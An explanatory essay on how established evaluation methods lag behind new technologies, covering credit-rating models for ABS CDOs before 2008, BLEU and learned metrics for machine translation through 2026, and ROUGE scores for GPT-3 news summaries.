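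The mix of assets in ABS CDOs then changed, but the assumed correlation of 0.3 within each sector did not. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) reports that securities related to mortgages made up only 21% of ABS CDOs in 1999 and 2000. The rest came from sources such as aircraft leases and credit-card debt, so the correlation between sectors mattered at least as much as the correlation within them. Several of those other sectors did badly in the recession of the early 2000s while mortgages did well, so CDO managers moved into mortgages, with the agencies' approval. By 2004 subprime mortgage securities commonly made up three-quarters or more of the pool, and a CDO's safety depended almost entirely on the 0.3 assumption, which had once been one of many.

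### Counting diversification twice

A corporate bond carries a lot of risk specific to the company, such as a failed product or a dishonest chief executive. Pooling bonds from a hundred companies dilutes these risks, which is a good reason to rate the pool's top tranche above the bonds in it.

An ABS is already diversified. It holds thousands of mortgages from all over the country, so one homeowner's divorce or one factory closure hardly affects it. The main remaining risk is that house prices fall or unemployment rises everywhere. Every other subprime ABS carries that risk too, so combining a hundred of them in a CDO reduces it very little. But the corporate model assumed that most of an ABS's risk was specific to that ABS and would be diluted in a CDO. The ABS group had already counted the benefit of spreading the mortgages across the country, and the CDO group counted it again.

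Cordell and colleagues give an example of when the second credit would have been fair. If Citigroup's securities had held mostly mortgages from the Northeast and Lehman's mostly ones from California, a CDO that bought from both would have been more diversified than either bank's securities. But each bank had already spread its mortgages across the country because the agencies rewarded it for doing so.

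The thinness of BBB tranches made things worse. Cordell and colleagues report that losses of 8% on the underlying subprime mortgages would, on average, wipe out the BBB tranche. A tranche this thin can go from no loss to total loss when mortgage losses rise by a few percentage points. Since pools from the same years had similar loss rates, their BBB tranches tended to fail together. In early 2007 the consensus forecast for subprime losses was 3% to 5%, so losses of roughly twice the forecast would have made the CDOs built from BBB tranches worthless.

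In about 2006, some CDO specialists at a rating agency tried out of curiosity to rate an ABS CDO from the mortgages up. They started with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between mortgages, which fitted the ratings ABS tranches usually received. They then simulated losses in many ABSs, recorded which BBB tranches failed together, and found a correlation of about 0.8 between the tranches. They never wrote it up because they knew their method was simple and because, as one of them told MacKenzie, ABS CDOs weren't "'under our watch' at the time".

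This figure was recalled in an interview about unpublished work, so its exact value deserves little weight. The direction is easier to trust because it follows from how ABSs work. Pooling removes the mortgages' individual risks, so tranches built from moderately correlated mortgages are strongly correlated.

### What the correlation does to losses

A short calculation shows how much the difference between 0.3 and 0.8 matters. It uses the simplest version of the Gaussian copula, the type of model behind the agencies' CDO software. Give each debt in the pool a hidden score:

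A = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

M is the state of the economy, which all the debts share, and Z is chance that affects only that debt. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights give A the same distribution and give any two debts' scores a correlation of ρ. A debt defaults if its score falls below a cut-off. For a default probability of 5%, the cut-off is −1.645, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 5% of the time.

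Now hold the economy fixed at some value of M. A debt defaults if its own luck is bad enough to push its score below the cut-off, which has the probability

Φ[(−1.645 − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, so this is also the share of the pool that defaults. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, derive the same result for a related model, in which only the shared risk affects the losses of a large pool. If defaulted debts pay nothing back, the share that defaults is the share lost.

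Losses exceed 30% when the expression in square brackets is above −0.524, the value below which a standard normal variable falls 30% of the time. Solving for M gives the condition

M < [−1.645 + 0.524 × √(1 − ρ)] / √ρ

For ρ = 0.3 the right-hand side is −2.20, and the economy is worse than that 1.4% of the time. For ρ = 0.8 it is −1.58, and the economy is worse than that 5.7% of the time. The same method gives the other figures below.

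| Correlation | Average loss | Median loss | Chance of losing over 30% | Chance of losing over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 0.01% | 5.7% | 3.3% |

The average loss is the same in every row, because correlation only changes how the losses are distributed. A higher correlation shifts losses from ordinary times to disasters, which is bad for the top tranche because it loses money only then. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 makes a loss of over 30% about four times as likely and a loss of over 50% about 25 times as likely. One interviewee told MacKenzie that assuming a correlation of even 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable to build.

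The median column suggests why nobody could look up the right number. At a correlation of 0.8, half of all outcomes have almost no losses, so a rater who watched such a pool through several good years would have concluded that it was extremely safe.

The 5% is a round number for illustration. S&P's software used a three-year default probability of only 0.49% for a BBB-rated ABS. By July 2009, 56% of the BBB-rated subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. With S&P's probability, the formula gives a chance of a result this bad of about 1 in 2.7 million if the correlation is 0.3, and about 1 in 660 if it is 0.8. The comparison is rough because the older securities had had more than three years to default. Still, it suggests that correlation accounts for much of the agencies' surprise, and that their default probabilities were probably also too low.

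### The losses

Cordell and colleagues identified 727 ABS CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, with a total value of $641 billion. They estimate that investors will lose $420 billion (65%), most of which had already been lost by March 2011. Losses ranged from 20% to 29% for CDOs issued from 1999 to 2003, then rose each year from 44% for 2004 to 84% for 2007. Even the senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average, and the junior AAA tranches lost 80%.

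Other totals are smaller because they were made earlier or cover fewer investors. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put losses on ABS CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its $1.4 trillion estimate for the whole crisis. Benmelech and Dlugosz count $218 billion in ABS CDO write-downs at major financial institutions, 42% of those institutions' total write-downs. Citigroup wrote down $34 billion on ABS CDOs and the insurer AIG $33 billion.

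The rise from 20% to 84% is consistent with framework lag, with errors growing as the product moved away from the one the model suited, but the later CDOs also contained mortgages that lenders had made carelessly at the top of a housing bubble. Comparing CDOs with subprime ABSs is more informative because it holds the mortgages, the rating agencies and the housing crash constant. By July 2009 only 0.1% of the AAA tranches of subprime ABSs from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. Many of them had lost their AAA rating, and a default rate is not the same measure as a write-down, but the gap between 0.1% and 55% is far too wide for that to explain. The borrowed corporate model failed for the top tranches of CDOs, even though the old Depression test more or less worked for those of ABSs.

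Corporate debt provides a second comparison. Moody's downgrades of corporate bonds in 2007 averaged 1.4 grades. Its downgrades of ABSs, CDOs and similar products averaged 4.7 grades that year and 5.6 in the first nine months of 2008. A larger share of corporate bonds than of these products received a downgrade in 2007, so the agencies did make mistakes about companies, but small ones. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within mortgages, since the crisis began in housing.

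Some of the losses came from the poor quality of the securities in the CDOs. *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012) compared ABSs that ended up in 528 CDOs with ABSs that did not. Among securities with the same initial rating, those in CDOs later had downgrades at least twice as severe. They still did 50% to 100% worse after adjusting for the interest they paid and other visible features. The people who assembled the CDOs were picking bonds that were worse than their ratings implied, either knowingly or because bad bonds paid more. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (Barnett-Hart, 2009) also blames mainly low-quality mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007. Neither finding shows that the correlation assumption was sound, because a CDO can survive a fair number of bad bonds if they don't all go bad together.

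### Fees or routine

The banks that assembled CDOs also chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency with a stricter correlation assumption would have approved smaller AAA tranches and lost business to its rivals. On this view, the agencies used a lenient assumption because it was profitable, not because their methods lagged behind the products they rated.

There is good evidence that fees affected ratings. Emails released by a US Senate subcommittee in 2010 show agency staff worrying about market share and doubting some of the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2012), cited by Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, found that many CDOs received AAA ratings on a far larger share of their debt than the agencies' own published guidelines justified. This finding is a problem for MacKenzie's explanation, because habit can explain why an agency followed an outdated rule but not why it made exceptions in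 the customer's favour.

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for "rating shopping", in which an issuer picks the agency that offers the best grade. Securities rated by only one agency were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than others of the same type and year, and those rated only by S&P did worst. S&P's assumptions about correlation were part of its appeal to issuers. For CDOs of corporate debt, it assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. When it updated its criteria in December 2005, it had to put tranches from 18 deals on watch, 14 of which no other agency had rated. But only about 6% of the securities in the study had a single rating, so shopping of this kind can't account for most of the collapse. An issuer could also have pressured two agencies at once by threatening to drop one, which the data would not show.

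Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses on AAA tranches between the main combinations of agencies that had rated them. This finding is equally consistent with the agencies making the same mistake and with their facing the same temptation to give high ratings.

MacKenzie doesn't deny that fees mattered, but he points out that S&P chose 0.3 in 2001, when ABS CDOs were a small market and the number looked strict. Another study found that, for comparable mortgages, the part of a subprime ABS rated below AAA shrank from roughly 24% of the total to 19% between 2005 and 2007. Agencies may well have loosened their standards that much to win business, but such a small change can't explain why ABSs defaulted between 12 and more than 300 times as often as S&P's software had assumed, depending on the rating.

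His best evidence is a product called the CDO-squared, a CDO made of tranches of other CDOs that hold corporate debt. It has the same layered structure as an ABS CDO, and the same banks would have paid the same agencies to rate it. But the CDO group handled both layers. It merged all the underlying corporate debts into one pool and ran the model on that, rather than reusing the ratings of the inner CDOs. Diversification therefore counted only once, and the raters noticed when the same company appeared in several of the inner CDOs. The stricter method made CDO-squareds less profitable to build, and the market stayed small.

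The agencies were not lenient here, which shows that they were capable of the right analysis and sometimes did it even when it lost them business. It is much less clear that the division between groups was the reason they didn't do it for ABS CDOs.

The two jobs differed in difficulty as well as in who did them. Most of the corporate debts in a CDO-squared had their own ratings, while an ABS CDO could hold tranches of well over a hundred ABSs, each with its own payment rules and thousands of mortgages. MacKenzie's interviewees thought that fully analysing all those mortgages was still not really practicable when he spoke to them, so a single group responsible for the whole product might have taken the same shortcut. However, a rough analysis was possible for anyone who had a reason to try it. Goldman Sachs began using a simplified model of the underlying mortgages around 2006 and got more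 pessimistic results, and the specialists who found 0.8 also used a simple method.

More money was also at stake in ABS CDOs than in CDO-squareds. Issuers sold $307.7 billion of ABS CDOs in 2006 alone, and nobody had built a business of that size on lenient ratings of CDO-squareds. An agency might start using a convenient number out of habit and keep it because changing it would be expensive. Neither the contrast with CDO-squareds nor the 2006 exercise rules this out. The specialists who found 0.8 in that exercise didn't pursue it because the product belonged to someone else, but a company that wanted to know would probably have made it easy for them to pass the result on. The most plausible account is that the agency adopted the number out of routine and kept it partly because of the fees.

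### Why others did not catch the error

Banks that built and sold CDOs bet their own money on the ratings. In late 2006 a group of traders at Morgan Stanley correctly expected subprime mortgages to go bad, and bought insurance on $2 billion of BBB tranches of ABSs. To cover the premiums, they sold insurance on about $16 billion of the top AAA tranches of ABS CDOs. Those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB tranche that the traders were betting against, so if enough BBB tranches failed together, the AAA tranches would fail too. The group lost about $9 billion. MacKenzie thinks the traders probably trusted the AAA label. Merrill Lynch had turned down an outside offer to take on $2 billion of its AAA tranches over a price difference of $800,000 a year, which suggests it saw almost no danger in keeping them.

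Careful investors in BBB tranches used to ask for the records of individual mortgages, spend up to a week reviewing them and sometimes demand that the lender replace the worst. But by 2006, CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB subprime tranches. Their managers had a day or less to look, and had to buy something if they wanted their fees. The mistaken ratings had driven out the investors most likely to notice the errors, which let lenders sell worse mortgages.

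Buyers of the top-ranked securities in a CDO had little reason to analyze them themselves. These securities often paid only about a quarter of a percentage point above the benchmark interest rate, and Hardie and MacKenzie argue that a proper analysis would have cost more than that margin could cover. Each round of repackaging made the securities harder to understand without increasing the mortgage payments that funded them.

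Even people who distrusted the Gaussian copula kept using it. *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports what mathematical modellers, mostly at banks, said about the model in the years before the crisis. Of the five who gave an opinion, four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. But their banks' accountants and risk controllers used the model, so a trader who switched to a different one risked losing the right to record a deal's expected profit on the first day, and bonuses depended on that profit.

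The agencies made one relevant correction. In 2004 Moody's noticed that CDOs were filling up with mortgage securities and introduced a method meant to capture the danger of many defaults at once. The method's correlation figures were still near 0.3. Arturo Cifuentes, who had helped design the agency's earlier method, later did a rough calculation and found that the new assumptions were, if anything, more relaxed than the old ones. Investors eventually pulled back, and worldwide sales of CDOs of all kinds fell from $551.7 billion in 2006 to $53.1 billion in 2008.

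## The BLEU score across three kinds of machine translation

Errors in scoring machine translation are easier to catch than the rating agencies' mistake, which stayed hidden until homeowners stopped paying. People can read the translations and say which is better. Researchers have also kept using one automatic score, BLEU, through several changes in the technology, so it can be compared with human judgment for different kinds of system.

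In rule-based translation, the oldest kind, linguists write dictionaries and grammar rules, and a program applies them. Phrase-based statistical translation, which dominated research in the 2000s, learns from large collections of text that people have translated. The system stores short sequences of words with their translations, then translates each new sentence by choosing and arranging stored pieces to make the result as probable as possible.

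Neural translation overtook statistical translation from about 2015. A neural network takes in the whole source sentence and produces the translation one small unit at a time, choosing each unit based on the source and the units already produced. The units are often fragments of words, so the network can produce wordings that appear nowhere in its training data. Large language models are also neural networks, but they learn mostly from ordinary text rather than translations.

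### How BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 because human evaluation was too slow and expensive to use for every change to a system. BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations of the same text. It measures the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the references, as a proxy for quality.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that match a reference. With the usual equal weights,

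BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short output, since a system could otherwise reach a high precision by translating only the easy words. If the output has c words and the reference closest in length has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, count the matches for one sentence from a US government evaluation. In all four reference translations, a man named Orejuela looks calm on his way to the plane that will take him to Miami. The system's version begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends "which will to Miami, Florida". It has 18 words, counting each punctuation mark as a word.

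| Length of sequence | Sequences in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 18 | 15 | 0.833 |
| 2 words | 17 | 10 | 0.588 |
| 3 words | 16 | 5 | 0.313 |
| 4 words | 15 | 3 | 0.200 |

The three unmatched words are "when", "taken" and the second comma, which is unmatched because no reference has more than one comma. The reference closest in length also has 18 words, so there is no brevity penalty. The four precisions multiply to 0.0306, and the fourth root of that is the BLEU score, 0.42. Researchers often multiply the score by 100, which gives 42 here. For a whole test set, BLEU pools the counts from all the sentences before calculating the precisions.

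Many different sentences can get the same score of 0.42. The output divides into eight chunks, with a break wherever a pair of neighbouring words doesn't appear in any reference. Rearranging the chunks destroys no matches, so at least 8! = 40,320 versions of the sentence score as well as the original. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". Replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" wouldn't lower the score either. No sensible system produces such sentences, so this shows that BLEU is crude, but not that it favours one technology.

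BLEU favors phrase-based systems because they assemble sentences from word sequences that human translators have used before, and BLEU rewards sequences that appear in the human reference translations. A system that expresses the same meaning in different words gets less credit. Developers also tuned most phrase-based systems on BLEU, adjusting their weights to maximize the score on a practice set. In S = Q + R, both practices raise R, the part of the score that comes from resemblance to the references.

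### A human editor and a rule-based system

Callison-Burch and colleagues compared BLEU scores with human judgments from the 2005 evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Seven entries translated Arabic into English. Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of a reference translation's content it kept. The entry the judges rated highest came sixth on BLEU.

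English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries all came from phrase-based systems trained on the same translated texts. Among those six, BLEU fitted the judges' adequacy ratings well, with an R² of 0.87. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line relationship with BLEU accounts for. Adding the seventh entry cut R² to 0.14 for adequacy, and from 0.74 to 0.002 for fluency.

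One source sentence reported Iran's announcement that its foreign minister, Kharazi, would boycott a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. The edited version used "will not attend" for the boycott and "interfering" for meddling, and the judges gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. The system in second place on BLEU left out the boycott and got 3 and 2. Yet the two translations had similar numbers of matches. The edited version matched 24 single words and twelve four-word sequences, and the system's output matched 27 and ten.

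With only seven data points, one unusual entry can greatly weaken any correlation, and the researchers singled this one out after seeing the results. Callison-Burch had also written the entry's system description, so he had an interest in explaining its low score. The entry also relied on a human editor, so it is not an example of a new translation technology.

The second test is closer to a real change of technology. The team compared translations from French to English by Systran, a commercial rule-based system, and two statistical systems of their own. They trained one on about 14 to 15 million words per language from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and the other on 1/64 of that, an amount chosen so that its BLEU score would be close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated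 Systran.

This comparison used the same assessors, sentences and score for both technologies, as a test for framework lag requires. But the statistical systems had an advantage besides their method. They were trained on the work of the Parliament's own translators, who also supplied the references, so they had been exposed to the house style and Systran had not. Including a statistical system trained on newspapers would have shown how much of the bias came from familiar vocabulary and how much from the way the systems build sentences.

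The paper concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system or comparing systems that use similar strategies, but not for comparing radically different ones. It also suggested revisiting research that had failed to raise BLEU scores, such as attempts to give statistical systems knowledge of grammar. Researchers may have abandoned good ideas if BLEU didn't reflect the improvements. The same concern applies to ROUGE, a related score for summaries.

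### Neural systems with lower scores and better translations

Ten years later, Shterionov, Nagle and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test with neural translation in *Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality for large-scale translation production*. They built a phrase-based and a neural system for each of five language pairs, using the same training data for both. Fifteen translation students, three for each pair and all native speakers of the target language, compared the systems' translations of 200 sentences. They saw the English source and the two translations in random order, and chose the better translation or called them equal.

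| From English to | BLEU, phrase-based | BLEU, neural | People preferred phrase-based | People preferred neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.4 | 39.4 | 24% | 39% |
| German | 53.1 | 47.5 | 34% | 53% |
| Italian | 57.0 | 42.0 | 19% | 56% |
| Japanese | 63.3 | 40.6 | 21% | 58% |
| Spanish | 54.8 | 49.2 | 28% | 62% |

In every language, the phrase-based system had the higher BLEU score, but people preferred the neural one. The gap was widest for Japanese, where the neural system was almost 23 points behind on BLEU, but the students preferred its translation 58% of the time and the phrase-based one 21% of the time.

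The team then looked at the sentences on which all three evaluators agreed. The neural translation had the lower BLEU score in 48% of the cases where the evaluators preferred it, while the phrase-based translation had the lower score in only 6% of the cases where they preferred that one. For Japanese, the figures were 59% and 0%.

BLEU nearly always matched human judgments when the older technology had done better, but it was little better than chance when the newer technology had. This asymmetry is stronger evidence of lag than the averages are, because BLEU's unreliability on single sentences can't explain it.

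A German example suggests why. In the English source, the ministry responsible for the economy and scientific policy must analyse all dossiers individually. The phrase-based output repeated a ten-word stretch of the reference translation almost word for word and scored 58, although its word order was wrong for German. The neural output was a correct sentence but scored 0 because its wording differed from the reference.

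The authors worked for KantanMT, a company that sold neural translation, so they had a commercial reason to tell customers not to worry about its low scores. But the evaluators came from five universities, and the random order made it harder for them to favour one system.

A more serious limitation is that the conditions were unusually unfavorable to neural translation. Each network trained for at most four days on a single graphics processor. The texts were legal, medical and technical, and such texts repeat stock phrases that a phrase-based system can store and reuse. The BLEU gaps in the table are therefore probably larger than they would have been for novels or conversation.

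Shterionov and colleagues summarise several comparisons from 2016 that found neural systems ahead on BLEU as well. Bentivogli and colleagues found that a neural system translating from English to German beat four statistical ones on BLEU and made fewer errors of grammar and word order. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues used United Nations documents and found neural systems ahead in all but three of 30 translation directions. In those three, the neural systems trailed by about one point, and extra training reversed the deficit in one. Google reported that its neural system, trained for about nine days on 96 graphics processors, did better both on BLEU and with human judges.

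These results are compatible with BLEU being biased against neural translation, since a large enough gain in quality can outweigh the bias. In 2016, relying on BLEU could have led a researcher with Google's computers to the right conclusion about which technology was better, but it could also have led a small vendor with one graphics processor and limited time to keep the worse system.

### Metrics that learn from human ratings

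The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. The report on its 2022 metrics competition had the subtitle "Stop using BLEU". By then the main alternatives were learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give. COMET represents the source, the output and the reference as lists of numbers that capture some of their meaning, so a translation need not lose points for using a good synonym. Google's MetricX applies a similar idea to a language model. Researchers also prompt general language models to grade translations, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge.

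COMET can give a high score to a translation whose wording differs from the reference, but its scores are reliable only when the translation resembles those in its training data. The 2022 version learned largely from human ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019, before large language models did much translating.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics with human ratings of around 20 systems per language pair. The table gives averages for 14 language pairs. Each figure is roughly the share of system pairs that the metric ranks in the same order as people do, and guessing would give about 0.5.

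| Metric | How it works | All systems | Without systems likely to have been tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | General language model with a prompt | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | Matches sequences of characters | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | Matches sequences of words | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| COMET-22 | Learned | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Learned, uses no reference | 0.526 | 0.551 |
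| Control | Sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.495 |

The learned metrics did worse than BLEU, the score they had replaced. COMETKiwi-22, one of the best metrics in 2022 that didn't need reference translations, barely beat a control that did not use the translations being scored.

Some of this comes from tuning. Developers now train translation systems to raise COMET or similar scores, or generate many translations and submit the one that scores highest. Excluding those systems raised COMET-22's agreement with people by 0.06 and hardly changed BLEU's. In 2005 BLEU had favoured systems tuned on BLEU. Twenty years later it had become a fairer measure, partly because few developers still tuned their systems on it.

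The last column is also the most direct evidence on large language models, because the remaining systems were mostly general-purpose models and public translation services. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on about 84% of pairs, while COMET-22 and BLEU both agreed on 77%. Tuning therefore explains why COMET did worse than BLEU, but not why it did no better than BLEU among these systems.

Lavie suggested in an interview with Slator, a trade publication, that metrics built on earlier data had picked up its biases. Lavie and colleagues also used longer, more difficult texts and many more languages than in earlier years, and they say they can't yet explain why the simple metrics did so well. The result fits framework lag, but the test had changed as well as the technology.

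XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with people in 2023, has declined similarly. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) checked a reference-free version against the 2025 human ratings of 37 systems in seven language pairs. Its rank correlation with people averaged 0.12, meaning it put only about 56% of the pairs it compared in the right order. The figure for MetricX-24 was about 65%. Both figures include systems that developers had tuned on metrics.

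BLEU treats the human reference as the ideal, which was reasonable when people translated much better than machines. In 2025, judges placed the professional reference between ninth and eleventh out of 19 for English to Russian. A system that translates better than the reference can lose points wherever its wording differs. BLEU's agreement with people was 0.15 lower in the language pairs with weak references than in those with the best ones. The drop was 0.03 for GPT-4.1, which scored translations without using the references.

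### Results from 2026

Kanojia and colleagues used the 2026 human evaluation to test chrF, a metric similar to BLEU that matches characters. With fresh human translations as references, chrF's ranking of 30 systems had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking, which means the two agreed on the order of roughly nine pairs in ten. The 2025 figures average over separate language pairs, so they are not comparable with this one. Matching text against references can therefore still give a good overall ranking of systems that include large language models, provided the references are good.

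Scoring translations against references works less well when a machine writes the references. The team also assembled a set of references from machine translations, 23% of which came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against that set, but people ranked it eighth. The overall chrF ranking still matched people's ranking about as closely as before, so the bias mainly helped GPT-5.5.

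Language-model judges may also reward resemblance, in their case to machine output. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that favoured machine translations edited by people over translations that people had written from scratch. The paper suggests that the judge may reward polish or penalise the freer choices people make when they write their own translation. Kanojia and colleagues report that translation from scratch came first in the human evaluation. Edited machine translation came second or eighth, depending on whether they averaged the ratings by document or by shorter segment. This makes the second explanation more worrying, because the judge would be penalising the best translations for looking less like machine output.

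Agreement between automatic metrics and human ratings is easier to find among similar systems. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared three language models on passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Gemini ranked first, Claude second and ChatGPT third, both on most automatic metrics and in the experts' ratings. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so one such match is weak evidence.

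The clearest sign of lag is an error that older systems could rarely make. A system trained only to translate English into Kazakh cannot produce Russian, but a general model can produce both and sometimes uses the wrong one. Kanojia and colleagues used two learned metrics together to pick the best machine translation for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the picks were in the wrong language, because the metrics had rated these fluent texts above correct translations. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian.

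Reference translations don't fully solve this. In 2025 some systems wrote Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. Lavie and colleagues used F1 scores to measure how well each method identified disastrous translations. F1 combines the share of these translations that a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A second human rater scored 86%, the language model Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.

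Language models are the best current option for ranking translation systems, but they are weaker at judging single passages. In 2025, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on single passages less often than BLEU did. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) notes that the best automatic methods scored only 9% to 13% at marking the exact location of errors, against 47% for a human annotator.

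Human ratings are also imperfect. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's annotators marked only 21% of the errors that highly skilled translators found, while XCOMET and a judge that used GPT-4o caught 33% to 44%. Some of that advantage may come from marking more text, since Kanojia and colleagues found that XCOMET flagged about nine times as many errors per paragraph as a human annotator. But if annotators miss most subtle errors, some of the metrics' apparent mistakes on strong systems may actually be the annotators'. Annotator error would not easily explain why COMET in particular improved once the tuned systems were gone.

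Developers have already begun to optimise for the new judges. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generated several translations of each passage and had language models vote on which to submit. Kanojia and colleagues count the system among the six strongest in the human evaluation, so the voting may well have improved the translations. But because of the voting, a similar judge could no longer grade the system independently.

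WMT's organisers have been fairly open about these limits. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which ranked systems by automatic metrics, warned that developers had optimised some systems for those metrics and that human results would replace the ranking. The organisers still used automatic scores that year to choose which systems people would judge, and some of the systems they chose wrote in the wrong language or script.

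## Summary and image scores that marked down better systems

ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, is closely related to BLEU and counts the wording that a machine's summary shares with a reference summary. Researchers score image generators by comparing statistics of many generated images with those of many real ones. Both scores were in routine use when new kinds of summarizers and image generators arrived, and in each case a research team asked people to judge the outputs of old and new systems.

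### GPT-3 and news summaries

ROUGE comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without other words in between. If that series has m words, the summary c words and the reference r words, then

ROUGE-L = 2m / (c + r)

The score is twice the number of words that the summary and reference share in order, divided by the total number of words in both. Researchers usually multiply it by 100. Suppose the reference is "the campus will open in 2026 after another delay". The summary "the campus will open in 2026" shares six words in order and scores 2 × 6 / (6 + 9) = 0.80. "Pupils must wait until 2026 for their new school" shares only the year and scores 2 × 1 / (9 + 9) = 0.11, although a reader might like it just as much.

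Until 2022 the leading summarisers were fine-tuned, meaning that developers trained them on large collections of articles paired with summaries. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared one of these, BRIO, with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that received only the article and an instruction to summarise it in a given number of sentences. The paper also tested T0, which follows instructions too, but whose training had included several of the standard summary collections.

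The team gathered 100 articles each from CNN and the BBC, all from March to June 2022, because GPT-3's training data might have included older test articles. Sixty people judged each set, with three people assigned to each article. They picked the best and worst summaries by their own standards and could pick more than one. The table shows the share of articles on which a majority chose each system.

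| | CNN, best | CNN, worst | BBC, best | BBC, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

ROUGE requires reference summaries, so the team calculated it on 500 older articles from each of four standard collections, including XSum, the one made from BBC articles.

| ROUGE-L | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
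| Daily Mail | 39.2 | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| XSum | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| Newsroom | not available | 21.4 | 22.2 |

The paper puts GPT-3's average deficit at 7 ROUGE points. GPT-3 trailed BRIO by about that much on CNN articles, but by 20 points on XSum. Earlier research had found that differences of 5 ROUGE points or more generally matched human preferences, so a developer who relied on that rule would have been fairly confident in picking the system that people liked less.

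The annotators often disagreed. All three chose GPT-3's summary as the best on fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one chose BRIO's on more than 60% of the CNN articles. GPT-3's CNN summaries were also longer, at about 68 words against BRIO's 58, so part of its lead may reflect a preference for longer summaries. And because people judged summaries of new articles while ROUGE scored summaries of old ones, the experiment compares how the two methods rank systems, not how they rate the same summaries. But annotators preferred GPT-3 by at least 20 points in both sets, while its ROUGE scores were clearly lower.

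### What the reference summaries rewarded

The CNN references were the bullet points that accompanied each article on the website, and the XSum references were each article's first sentence, which the collection's creators removed from the text to use as the summary. None of them had been written as an example of a good summary. A system trained on XSum learns to write a sentence whose facts may be missing from the text it is given, which encourages it to make things up. The annotators who disliked BRIO's summaries of BBC articles often complained of misleading or incorrect information.

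On about 30% of the BBC articles, BRIO's first summary was very poor, and the researchers replaced it by hand with a better one. BRIO still came last on most of them.

T0's results are a check on whether familiarity with the references explains the scores. T0 had trained on three of the four collections and beat GPT-3 on all three, by between 4 and 15 points. It finished slightly behind on Newsroom, the one it had not trained on. In terms of S = Q + R, most of its advantage looks like R, the part of the score that comes from resemblance.

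Goyal and colleagues also tested seven metrics that use only the article and the summary, which should avoid this problem. Two measured overall quality and five measured factual accuracy, and none reproduced people's ranking on both CNN and BBC material. One reason they give is that developers had trained some of the metrics, including FactCC, on reference summaries as examples of good work, so the references still affected the scores. The other is that developers had designed metrics such as QuestEval to catch the mistakes of older fine-tuned systems, and had tested them only on those systems.

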